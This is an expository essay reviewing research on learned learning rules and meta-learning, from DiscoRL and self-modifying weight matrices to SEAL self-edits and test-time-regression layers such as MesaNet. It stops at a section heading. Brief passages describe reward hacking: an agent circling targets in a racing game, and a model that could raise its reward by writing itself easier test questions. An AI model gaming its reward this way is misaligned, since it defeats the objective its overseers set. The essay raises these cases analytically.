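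With Gao and Gao's circuit, which is newer than both, people can now write down most of the procedure that models with up to 8 billion weights use for one task, sorting short sentences under two arbitrary labels. They can use this description to predict what will happen if no label repeats or if a sentence changes class, but they can't yet predict how the reading heads will divide their attention in a longer prompt.

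For several dozen tasks with short answers, such as giving opposites or capitals, researchers can find the vector that makes a model perform the task, in models with up to 70 billion weights. They cannot explain in detail how the model computes the vector or what the later layers do with it. When a model learns a programming library from its manual, or adjusts to corrections over a long conversation, nobody seems to have described a procedure that would predict the result. Most practical use of in-context learning is closer to these examples than to sorting sentences under "foo" and "bar". Nobody has measured how much of that use people can state as a procedure, but judging by the range of tasks researchers have analysed, a few per cent would be a generous guess.

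## How can a system learn what to predict and how to update itself?

People wrote the rule that updates a language model's weights during training, but an outer loop can also produce such a rule. In reinforcement learning, the rule has to determine both the size and direction of each weight change and what the agent learns to predict, because most agents also learn to make predictions about their own future.

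### What people usually decide

In standard reinforcement learning, a person decides that the agent will predict future reward. The value function gives each state a value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the only reward is 1 at the end of a corridor, the values are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, counting back from the last state.

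Values help because rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them. An agent that moves from a state worth 0.81 to one worth 0.9 can treat the move as progress immediately. Agents usually learn values by bootstrapping, which means using one prediction to update another. The target for a state is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the agent's current prediction for the next state, so the reward's effect on the predictions spreads back along the corridor one state at a time.

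People invented the value function, bootstrapping, and the formulas that turn values into changes in behaviour. An outer loop could in principle find replacements for all of these, but researchers first had it adjust only a couple of numbers.

### Differentiating through an update

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, kept the value function and let the outer loop set $\gamma$, along with a second number that controls how far the target relies on bootstrapping. Call these settings $\eta$. The agent first updates its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ using the current settings. It then gathers new experience, and an outer objective $J'$ measures how well the updated weights do on it. The meta-gradient is the rate at which this later result would change with the settings:

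$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial\eta}=\frac{\partial J'}{\partial\theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}.$$

Suppose the agent's estimate of a state's value is a single number, $\theta=0$. It receives a reward of 1 and predicts a value of 2 for the next state. With $\gamma=0.5$, the target is $1+0.5\cdot2=2$, and a learning rate of 0.5 moves the estimate halfway there, to $\theta'=1$. The agent later observes a total reward of 3, so the squared error is 4. A small increase in $\gamma$ would have raised the target by twice that increase and the estimate by the same amount as $\gamma$, so $d\theta'/d\gamma=1$. The squared error therefore changes at a rate of $-2(3-1)\cdot1=-4$ as $\gamma$ increases. An outer step of size 0.05 raises $\gamma$ to 0.7. With this value, the same update would have given an estimate of 1.2 and a squared error of 3.24.

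MAML's outer step works the same way, but adjusts the starting weights. In a small test, Xu and colleagues used a process that alternated between a reliable reward of 0.1 and pure noise, and allowed a separate $\gamma$ for each state. The method learned a high $\gamma$ where the reward was reliable and a low one where it was noise, which keeps the noise out of the targets. It also set a record at the time on 57 Atari video games. But the rest of the algorithm was fixed, and people still had to choose a discount factor for the outer objective. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) replaced the formula for the target with a neural network and trained that network by meta-gradients.

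### A prediction with no assigned meaning

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) went further with Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a method that does not tell the agent what to predict.

1. In each state, the agent outputs the probabilities of its possible actions and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one. Nobody specifies what the numbers stand for.
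2. After every 20 steps, a second network reads the record of those steps from last to first. For each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability the agent had given to its chosen action, and the vectors for the current and the next state.
3. For each step, this network outputs a number $\hat\pi$, which sets how much more or less likely the chosen action should become, and a vector $\hat y$, which is the target for $y$.
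4. The agent changes its weights in the direction
$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big],$$
where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $y$ is from its target, and $\alpha_y$ sets the weight of the second term.
5. After several such updates, the outer loop measures how much reward the agent now collects. It follows the meta-gradient back through the updates and adjusts the second network.

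The second network is the learned update rule. It doesn't receive the state itself or a list of the available actions, so it can train agents in environments with different states and actions.

The vector $y$ has no meaning at first. The agent does not use it to choose actions, and it affects behaviour only if the second network uses it to set $\hat\pi$, which does not help while $y$ is random. It can become useful because some training episodes last up to 2,000 steps, while each record covers only 20. If a reward arrives at step 500, an update based on steps 100 to 120 can reflect it only through the vectors the agent produced along the way. The rule therefore has to set targets that make $y$ different in states that lead to reward, and use that difference when it adjusts the actions. Each ability is useless without the other, so this is hard to discover by small steps.

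Oh and colleagues found the training very unstable. They had to add penalties for large targets and overconfident outputs, and a separate procedure that tuned each environment's learning rate during training. People have to choose the learning rate by hand when they use the finished rule to train an agent in a new environment, as they do with ordinary algorithms.

### What the vector came to contain

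In some of the toy training environments, the agent walked around a grid collecting objects. In others, its first action determined a reward that came only at the end. LPG did better than A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, in most of these environments. The researchers also trained a version that kept the usual value function and learned only how to adjust the actions. It did much worse than the full version and not clearly better than A2C, so most of the gain came from letting LPG learn what to predict.

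To see what the agent was predicting, the researchers held its behaviour fixed in a new grid world and let LPG update only $y$. Some of the 30 numbers in $y$ became large near rewarding objects, and these high numbers then spread to neighbouring squares, much as values do. The researchers also trained a small network to read the true values from $y$ and tested it on grid worlds not used in training. For the discount factor LPG had been using, 0.995, the network did almost as well as a standard value learner. It also worked for discount factors down to 0.9, for which the standard learner's single number was not enough. A discount factor of 0.995 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 200 steps and one of 0.9 to roughly 10, so $y$ contained information about both near and distant rewards.

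Since this evidence comes from a probe, the rule may not use all of that information. The vector may also contain other things that help the agent learn, such as which states it visits, an example from *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024).

A learned prediction also comes with fewer guarantees. Standard methods are proven to converge to the correct values on small problems. LPG's predictions could in principle cycle or diverge, because the outer loop rewards only the agent's final performance. In tests on 128 grid worlds, though, agents that started with different random vectors ended up with almost the same ones. People know what a value function predicts before the agent has learned anything, but they had to run experiments to find out what LPG's predictions mean. Their findings apply to the kinds of world they tested.

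The researchers then used the rule, unchanged, to train agents on Atari games, which are far more complex than the environments it was trained on. The agents beat human scores on 14 games. They did better than A2C on a few, such as *Tutankham*, but learned slowly on *Breakout* and were behind A2C overall. In 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that no learned rule with so little built-in structure had yet outperformed the best hand-designed ones.

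### DiscoRL

That changed with DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) developed at Google DeepMind. It works much like LPG, but on a far larger scale. Each agent makes familiar predictions, such as the value of an action, and others with no set meaning. A neural network called the meta-network takes the agent's outputs and rewards and defines the loss that the agent minimises to update both its behaviour and its predictions. The meta-network begins with random weights, so the first agents learn by a random rule.

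Hundreds of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment but all sharing the meta-network. The outer loop measures how well they perform after learning, calculates the meta-gradient for each, and adjusts the meta-network so that they would have learned better. This takes a lot of computation and memory, because the calculation has to run back through the agents' learning and needs a record of it. The team developed several techniques to save memory, such as discarding intermediate results and computing them again when needed. Once the search is over, the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents by itself.

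The team produced two rules. They trained the first, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games, which in 2020 had been used for testing rather than training. They tested it on two collections that were not part of its training: ProcGen, whose game levels are generated by a program, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both collections to the training environments to produce Disco103. They also tested both rules on three environments that neither had been trained on: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL either beat the best existing algorithms or came close to them. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more experience than those used in the search. The rules improved as the number and variety of training environments grew, as LPG had.

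Kemaev and colleagues also examined the predictions that had no set meaning and found that they identify events a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and changes in the agent's policy entropy. Policy entropy measures how undecided an agent is. With two actions, it is about 0.69 when both are equally likely and about 0.20 when the agent chooses one of them 95% of the time.

The large rewards are unsurprising, since a value function would reflect them too. A forecast of entropy is stranger because it concerns how unsure the agent will be about its own actions rather than anything in the game, and a value function does not capture that. The meta-network might use this forecast to give less weight to an agent's predictions when the agent is about to become unsure what to do, but that is only a guess. The weights of Disco103 are public, so others can run the rule and test such guesses.

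### What the search could not change

DiscoRL's outer loop learned the loss function and the meaning of some predictions. People decided that an agent should have a policy and a set of predictions, and that it should learn by minimising a loss with gradient descent. They also designed the meta-network, which determines the rules that the search can reach. However many environments the team adds, the search cannot reach a rule that gives the agent a new kind of memory or has it learn without a loss. This restriction is partly why the method works. The meta-gradient can only improve the current rule in small steps, so the range of possible rules must be wide enough to contain good ones and smooth enough for those steps to reach them. People needed insight to find such a range, and would need it again to extend it.

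The reward is also fixed. Games come with a score, and the outer loop evaluates each learning rule by the score its agents reach. For many real tasks, nobody knows how to write down a good reward, and a better learning rule doesn't solve that problem. If a racing game gives points for hitting targets, and an agent can earn more by circling past the same three than by finishing the race, agents with a better learning rule will learn to circle sooner.

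### Networks that rewrite their own weights

In LPG and DiscoRL, the rule and the learner are separate networks, and the rule stops changing when the search ends. Since the early 1990s, Schmidhuber has worked on networks that are both rule and learner. In 1991 he built networks that output the weights of other networks, and from 1992 he built networks that can inspect and change their own weights. The first of these self-modifying networks had special units that addressed its weights one at a time by number.

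Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, explain why one might want a weight matrix that programs itself. When a slow network programs a fast one, the slow network's weights are still fixed after training. Adding a third network to program the slow one would only move the problem up a level, as a third loop does. A self-programming matrix avoids the problem because it needs no other network to program it.

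Leaving out a normalising step, their matrix $W$ turns each input $x$ into an output $y$, a key $k$, a query $q$ and a number $\beta$, and then changes itself:

$$(y,k,q,\beta)=Wx,\qquad W\leftarrow W+\sigma(\beta)\,(Wq-Wk)\,k^{\top}.$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes $\beta$ into a learning rate between 0 and 1. The matrix looks up what it currently returns for $k$ and for $q$, and moves the first towards the second. For example, take two of its rows, with $k=(1,0)$, $q=(0,1)$ and a learning rate of 0.5:

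$$\begin{pmatrix}2&6\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\ \rightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}4&6\\2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key selects the first column and the query selects the second, so the first column moves halfway towards the second. The rows that produce $k$, $q$ and $\beta$ belong to the same matrix and change in the same step, so the matrix also changes how it will update itself on the next input.

Gradient descent trains only the values that $W$ starts with. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) replaces attention in a transformer with such matrices and describes their starting values as a seed algorithm for self-modification. People fixed the form of every change, the objective of the outer loop, and the rest of the network.

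Irie and colleagues tested whether self-modification is useful. On six ProcGen video games at once, a network with the self-modifying matrix scored 20.0 on new levels, compared with 15.3 for the same network without self-modification. Erasing the changes every 50 steps lowered the score to 16.1. But a network in which a fixed slow part programs a fast part scored 18.6, and the 1.4-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The two networks were also about equal at learning new image classes from a few examples. The self-modifying network did somewhat better when the images suddenly switched from handwritten characters to photographs, classifying 53.3% of the photographs correctly against 50.4%. So changing weights during use clearly helped, but the evidence that changing the update rule also helps is weaker.

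The researchers could say little about what the learned rule does. They found that the learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, but could not interpret them further. They also warn that nothing guarantees the network's changes to itself will keep serving the objective it was trained for in the long run. Some of Schmidhuber's other systems do include a check. In the reinforcement learners he proposed in 1994, which could modify how they modified themselves, a separate procedure judged changes by whether the agent went on to collect more reward per unit of time.

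### Language models that write their own training data

The network with the self-referential matrix had about a million weights. A language model with billions of weights can hardly output a change to each one, but it can write text that an ordinary training program uses to update them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) call this text a self-edit and their method SEAL. A self-edit contains training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate.

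In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, reads a passage and lists implications of it. A fine-tuning program trains the model on this list. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. For each of 50 passages, the outer loop tries five self-edits, keeps the one that led to the most correct answers, and trains the model to write more like it. The table shows accuracy after two rounds, for one passage at a time and for 200 together.

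| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helps. The outer loop taught the model to break a passage into separate, simple facts, which are easier to absorb, and the model then wrote slightly better training material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 did. Some of the improvement may come from length, since self-edits grew more detailed over the rounds and simply asking the model for longer ones also helps. But Zweiger and colleagues found that the outer loop adds a further gain of about the same size.

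A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which the model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Each self-edit was a set of choices from a menu of options, such as rotating the examples or changing the number of training passes. Llama-3.2-1B solved none of the test puzzles from examples in the prompt. With self-edits, it succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts (20%) before the outer loop and 29 of 40 (72.5%) after. The test was small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles. A configuration worked out by hand solved every puzzle, though the researchers had picked puzzles that a good configuration could solve.

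SEAL learned what to write and which options to pick from a menu. People supplied the menu, the fine-tuning method, the instruction to list implications and the test questions. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. Like SEAL, though, the follow-up limits self-edits to data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. The inner algorithm is therefore still gradient descent, as in MAML, and it trains on sentences that anyone can read.

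Testing self-edits is also slow. Each one takes 30 to 45 seconds because the program has to fine-tune and evaluate a whole model. The model also gradually forgets earlier passages as it absorbs new ones, and the outer loop did nothing to discourage this. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions, so that the method would work on text that comes without them. The model would then control part of the outer objective and could raise its reward by asking easier questions.

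### Agents that change another network during training

Since November 2026, two groups have reported language models that act on a network more directly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read and wrote the weights of other networks without any training program. When asked to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, Astra found a fault that made the model's reasoning loop and corrected it by editing about 130,000 weights (0.016% of the total). The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its score on a test of following instructions also roughly tripled, although Astra had not been asked to improve this. Astra also wrote small game-playing networks from scratch that beat networks trained by a standard algorithm for 100 million steps.

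In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the group for publishing its complete logs but notes that the eight experiments differ in strength. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. In all eight, people chose the network and the goal, and Astra's reasoning replaced the update rule. Unlike DiscoRL's meta-network, which is a fixed function, Astra's reasoning may treat the next network differently.

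doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent with wider powers. The company puts a language model inside another network's training run, where it reads the network's internal state, works out what the network is failing to learn, and responds. It can change the training data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. The agent also makes its own measuring tools. One of them, the "phantom gradient", measures demands that the network cannot yet meet. The agent ranks candidate programs by how well they would meet such a demand, and builds the best one into the network as a new layer. Gradient descent continues to train everything else, including how much the network relies on the new layer.

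In one experiment on text versions of classical algorithms, an ordinary transformer learned to solve problems of the sizes it trained on but failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Layers that the agent added during training raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. A short program can solve the in-between sizes because it applies the same rule to every size, whereas gradient descent moves toward whatever lowers the training loss fastest. The agent's layers did not have the same effect when they were present from the start of training. The company calls some of the layers "alien" because they are so odd. While the network processes an input, one of these layers computes gradients of the network's hidden activations and uses them to correct errors.

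In the last experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and modified itself. Its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71% with an added layer that reads the model's own activations. According to doubleAI, people will soon set only the goal and the rules. This system leaves fewer parts of the learner fixed than any other described here. But a language model makes the decisions in the outer loop, and its skill at making them presumably comes from its earlier training. A higher mathematics score does not show that the model has become better at redesigning networks. To test that, someone would have to let the improved model do the next redesign and compare its work with the original model's.

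## What is visible when the inner learner is designed into the architecture?

Researchers had to examine the internals of trained transformers to discover that some of them fit a small model to their prompt. Engineers can also design a layer to do this. They specify an inner loss and a method for reducing it, so people know these parts of the inner learner before training begins. The layer applies the method to whatever text it reads, both in training and in use. Ordinary training of the whole network determines everything else.

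### Weights that serve as memory

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes networks with "fast weights", which change with every input and act as a short-term memory. A second network controls these changes, as in the networks Schmidhuber built in 1991.

Linear attention, which in an earlier example carried out one step of gradient descent, is also a fast-weight memory. For each token, the layer computes a key $k$ and a value $v$, and adds their product to a matrix:

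$$M\leftarrow M+vk^{\top}.$$

Multiplying the matrix $M$ by a query $q$ retrieves what is stored under a matching key. If the memory has stored "Dursley" under the key "Mrs", it can complete a later "Mrs", as the two-head copying circuit does. Standard attention keeps every key and value, so its memory and work per token grow with the text, while $M$ stays the same size.

However, stored items interfere with each other when their keys overlap. Suppose a layer stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory is now $5(1,0)+10(0.6,0.8)=(11,8)$, so looking up the first key returns 11 instead of 5.

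A layer called DeltaNet reduces the problem with the delta rule. It first checks what the memory already returns for the new key, and writes only the difference:

$$M\leftarrow M+\beta\,(v-Mk)\,k^{\top}.$$

In the example, the memory returns 3 for the second key, so with $\beta=1$ the layer writes 7 rather than 10. A third option is the matrix that best fits both pairs by least squares.

| Method | Memory | Returned for first key (stored 5) | Returned for second key (stored 10) |
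|---|---|---|---|
| Adding (linear attention) | (11, 8) | 11 | 13 |
| Delta rule | (9.2, 5.6) | 9.2 | 10 |
| Least squares | (5, 8.75) | 5 | 10 |

Even least squares has a limit. If keys are lists of 128 numbers, no matrix can store more than 128 arbitrary pairs without error.

### A loss, a model and an optimizer

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, show that these layers and many others are variations on one problem. Each looks for a function $m$ that turns the keys so far into their values, by making

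$$\tfrac12\sum_{i}\gamma_i\,\|v_i-m(k_i)\|^2$$

small, and then outputs $m(q)$. A designer chooses how much each past pair counts (the $\gamma_i$), what kind of function $m$ is, and how the layer searches for it. They call this test-time regression, because the layer fits a new function to every text.

DeltaNet uses a matrix and takes one gradient step per token. Linear attention also uses a matrix but ignores the overlap between keys, which has been proposed as the reason it performs worse. Mamba-2 amounts to linear attention in which older key-value pairs gradually count for less. Standard attention also fits the scheme, but it has to keep all the pairs. It averages the stored values, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match the query.

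### MesaNet solves the inner problem exactly

The 2023 study of transformers trained as sequence predictors included a layer that solved the least-squares problem directly. That layer had to process tokens one at a time, so it was very slow to train, and it could not forget old tokens without numerical trouble. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, removed both obstacles. At every token $t$, their layer finds the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes

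$$\mathcal{L}_t(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\zeta_{tt'}\,\|v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\|^2+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^{\top}).$$

The factor $\zeta_{tt'}$ makes older pairs count for less. It is a product of forget gates $\gamma$, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from each token. The second term penalises large entries in $\Phi$, and $\Lambda$ sets its strength. The layer's output is the best matrix times the query:

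$$\hat\Phi_tq_t=G_t\,(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t,$$

$$G_t=\gamma_tG_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top},\qquad H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top}.$$

Here $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes the new pair. The layer can discard the old tokens because the running totals $G$ and $H$ contain all it needs.

This is easy to check by hand with single numbers in place of lists. For the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a penalty of 1 and no forgetting, $G=2\cdot1+4\cdot2=10$ and $H=1^2+2^2=5$. The best weight is therefore $10/(5+1)=10/6$, and the output for a query of 3 is 5.0. One step of gradient descent gave 3.0, and least squares without a penalty gives 6. The penalty matters less as examples accumulate, so a third example on the same line, (3, 6), would raise the output to 5.6.

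Forget gates help when the text changes. Suppose the third example is (2, −4), from a line that slopes the other way. Without forgetting, the weight becomes $2/10=0.2$, a compromise between the two lines. With a forget gate of 0.1 at that step, the totals become $G=1-8=-7$ and $H=0.5+4=4.5$, and the weight is about −1.27, much closer to the new slope of −2.

Inverting a matrix for every token would take a lot of computation, so the layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution step by step. The researchers trained with 30 steps, which makes the layer's arithmetic roughly 30 times that of linear attention. The layer could still generate text at a competitive speed, because moving data in and out of memory takes most of the time. If each head stops as soon as its error is small enough, the average falls to about 9 steps with no loss in performance.

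Von Oswald and colleagues compared layers in models with the same surrounding architecture, about 1 billion weights and the same 50 billion tokens of training text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. A longer attention window helps a lot on the "long-range" reasoning benchmarks but not much on the "short-range" ones. In the scrambling test, the model had to unscramble words after seeing 100 examples.

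| Layer | Long-range reasoning | Short-range reasoning | Recall from the text | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 41.6 | 50.5 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 51.6 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 50.5 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Attention, window of 4 tokens | 31.2 | 49.6 | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Attention, window of 1,024 tokens | 45.7 | 51.4 | 40.8 | 6.7 |
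| Full attention | 45.5 | 51.6 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet has the best recall of the recurrent layers, but full attention still scores more than ten points higher. A better optimizer for the same problem could not close the gap, because MesaNet already uses the best matrix for its keys and values, and a single matrix of that size holds too little. On the benchmarks in the short-range column, a model that attends to only four tokens at a time does almost as well as the others, so a high score there doesn't show that a model can use long context.

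Averages also don't show where in a text each layer does well. Most recurrent layers predicted roughly the first 64 tokens better than the transformer did and then fell behind, but MesaNet kept its lead past the 512th token.

### Larger inner models

A designer can also make the inner model more powerful. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, introduced test-time training layers, whose memory can be any small neural network $f$ with weights $W$. For each token $x_t$, the layer takes a gradient step on

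$$\ell(W;x_t)=\|f(\theta_Kx_t;W)-\theta_Vx_t\|^2,$$

and then outputs $f(\theta_Qx_t;W)$. The inner loop changes only $W$. The outer loop trains the matrices $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$, and so decides what the inner model has to predict, and from what. To save time, the layer computes gradients for 16 tokens at once.

Sun and colleagues tried both a linear inner model and a two-layer network in language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Like a transformer, both versions kept improving as the text grew to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, stopped improving after 16,000. The two-layer version was slow because the hardware had to move so many fast weights in and out of memory.

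Titans and Atlas, two designs from Ali Behrouz's group at Google, change the optimizer as well. Titans adds momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Atlas fits a window of recent tokens instead of only the latest one.

| Layer | Pairs in the inner loss | Inner model | Inner optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | the latest | matrix | one gradient step |
| Test-time training layers | the latest 16 | matrix or small network | one gradient step |
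| Titans | the latest batch | small network | gradient steps with momentum |
| Atlas | a sliding window | matrix or small network | Muon, an approximate second-order method |
| MesaNet | all, with forgetting | matrix | exact solution |

Both groups reported gains over earlier layers, but the size of these gains is uncertain. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the Titans and Atlas experiments used the same learning rate for every model, and that some of the scores the Atlas paper reports for rival models came from earlier work that used a different tokenizer.

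More recent designs fall between these. *OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives DeltaNet a separate step size for each number in the key, which brings it closer to MesaNet's exact solution with little extra computation. This improved recall by 32% over DeltaNet in models with 340 million weights. In *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), the memory consists of several matrices. For each number in the output, the layer favours the matrix that has been predicting well, so the name "Harry" can have different associations in a passage about a singer and in one about a wizard.

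In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to the whole network. They describe a model and its training as a set of nested learning problems that run at different speeds. In a transformer, attention adapts to every token and the feedforward blocks never change after training, with nothing in between. They compare this to a form of amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Their model, Hope, adds memory blocks that change at intermediate speeds and a module that learns its own update algorithm. They tested it on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about long texts, and call the results promising. But people no longer write the whole inner update rule, so some of what is visible in the simpler layers is not visible in Hope.

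### Designed learners in deployed models

Some widely used language models already contain inner learners of the simpler kind. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which combine the delta rule with a forget gate, and the rest use full attention. Three teams arrived at this ratio independently. With fewer attention layers, the models lost recall, and with more, they used too much memory. Removing the Gated DeltaNet layers multiplied perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. The comparison is uneven because there are three times as many Gated DeltaNet layers, but they are clearly essential.

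*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) covers five such hybrids, with 30 billion to over 300 billion weights, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Kimi-Linear. Many people use these models, so the question of what people can see in a designed inner learner applies to systems already in wide use.

### What the design reveals

When the inner learner is designed into a layer, we know which algorithm the layer runs and where it stores the result. MesaNet's output is an exact sum of contributions from past tokens. In the worked example, $(H+\Lambda)^{-1}q=3/6=0.5$, so the first example contributes $2\cdot1\cdot0.5=1$ to the output and the second contributes $4\cdot2\cdot0.5=4$, for a total of 5. Anyone who still has the text can do this calculation for every head, whereas Akyürek and colleagues needed probes even to guess at the intermediate steps of an ordinary transformer.

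Because the objective is known, von Oswald and colleagues could also calculate how hard each head's inner problem was. In nearly every layer, one or two heads had a problem that got harder as the text went on, and these heads often forgot almost nothing. The other heads' problems stayed easy throughout. From this, people can tell which heads keep a long record, but not what the record contains.

But people can know a layer's code without knowing what the layer does for the network. Designers usually explain test-time training layers as memories that store values under keys and retrieve them with queries. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on two such designs, LaCT and ViTTT, in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They reversed the inner updates, so that each step raised the inner loss, and retrained the models from scratch. LaCT's perplexity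 on text improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Replacing queries with keys also made almost no difference, although a memory should need the right query to retrieve anything. Extra inner steps in a trained model lowered the inner loss but made the predictions worse.

Liu and colleagues proved that layers of this type can be rewritten as a form of linear attention, even when the inner model has several layers. In their view, the inner loop mixes information from past tokens in a way the rest of the network has learned to use, rather than storing and retrieving it. They also removed LaCT's refinements one by one. Updating only the last layer of the inner model improved perplexity to 15.93, and reducing everything to plain linear attention raised it only to 16.80.

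The evidence from extra steps is weak, since any network may do worse when someone changes a part it was trained with. The reversal is more striking, but it depends on the inner loss. LaCT and ViTTT reward agreement between the inner model's output and the value instead of measuring a squared error, so the basic update just adds the value, as linear attention does. If the update changes sign, the network can compensate by learning to produce values with the opposite sign. This does not work for the delta rule, which wrote $10-3=7$ for the second key in the earlier example. With the signs of both the update and the value reversed, it would write $10+3=13$, and the memory would return 16 instead of 10. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans and Atlas, but they have not tested this, and those designs use squared errors.

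For LaCT and ViTTT, at least, the designers' own description led to wrong predictions about the layer. Judged by those predictions, the layers were not fully legible, even though people had written every line of the inner algorithm.

Even where the description is right, people know that a MesaNet head solves a least-squares problem but not what the keys and values in that problem represent. People supplied the inputs and answers in the worked example, but a language model computes its own keys and values, using matrices that the outer loop has trained. A weight of 10/6 means that the value rises by about 1.67 for each unit of the key, which people can't interpret without knowing what the key and value stand for.

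An exact formula for the memory does not close this gap either. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to linear attention over all its training examples. This has always been true of ordinary networks, yet they remain hard to interpret.

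### Reading the fast weights

Finding out what a layer has learned from a text requires interpreting its fast weights, and most of their content may have nothing to do with the text. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* reports that in a typical Gated DeltaNet head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a single direction accounts for 85% of the memory's energy (the sum of its squared entries). This direction appears whatever the prompt is, even if it consists of random tokens. The remainder contains what the head has read, and about six directions hold 90% of its energy. Small trained modules could also predict the deep layers' memories from the activations of early layers, well enough to leave the model's output nearly unchanged. Much of what the deep layers store must therefore already be present early in the network.

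*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) is the most direct attempt to read such a memory. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each state of the memory from a few of them. Each pattern has the same form as a single write to the memory, a key times a value, so it can replace one. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, some patterns were easy to describe. One appeared at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another at fragments of names that the text had just introduced.

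Young then replaced the model's own write with the matching pattern at 4,851 places. In 92.4% of cases, this kept the model's output closer to the original than removing the write without replacing it. That is a low bar, but random patterns did worse than no replacement. For eight patterns that Young examined closely, a formula with no adjustable numbers predicted very accurately how adding the pattern would change the model's output. Young also used the formula to steer the model toward plausible but unlikely words, which ranked between 100th and 1,000th among the possible next tokens. Such a word appeared in a third of the continuations without any change, and in all of them after three strong writes to the memory. Words that did not suit the context never appeared.

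These results come mostly from one head in each of a few layers of a small model. When Young repeated the replacement test on a model with 4 billion weights, the patterns beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The larger model's dictionary rebuilt the memory more accurately than the smaller model's did, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the patterns match what the model writes. The patterns also depended on the autoencoder's random start. Fewer than 1% of them matched closely between two runs on the same model, so two investigators could get different lists of what the same memory contains.

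## Does a more efficient learned procedure become harder for people to follow?

An efficient learning procedure reaches a given level of performance from few examples or in few steps. People wrote, and can explain, the procedures that train today's networks. If outer loops keep finding better ones, people may come to rely on procedures that nobody can explain. Whether this has to happen is partly a theoretical question, but researchers have also analysed several learned rules in detail, with mixed results.

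### The argument and the reply

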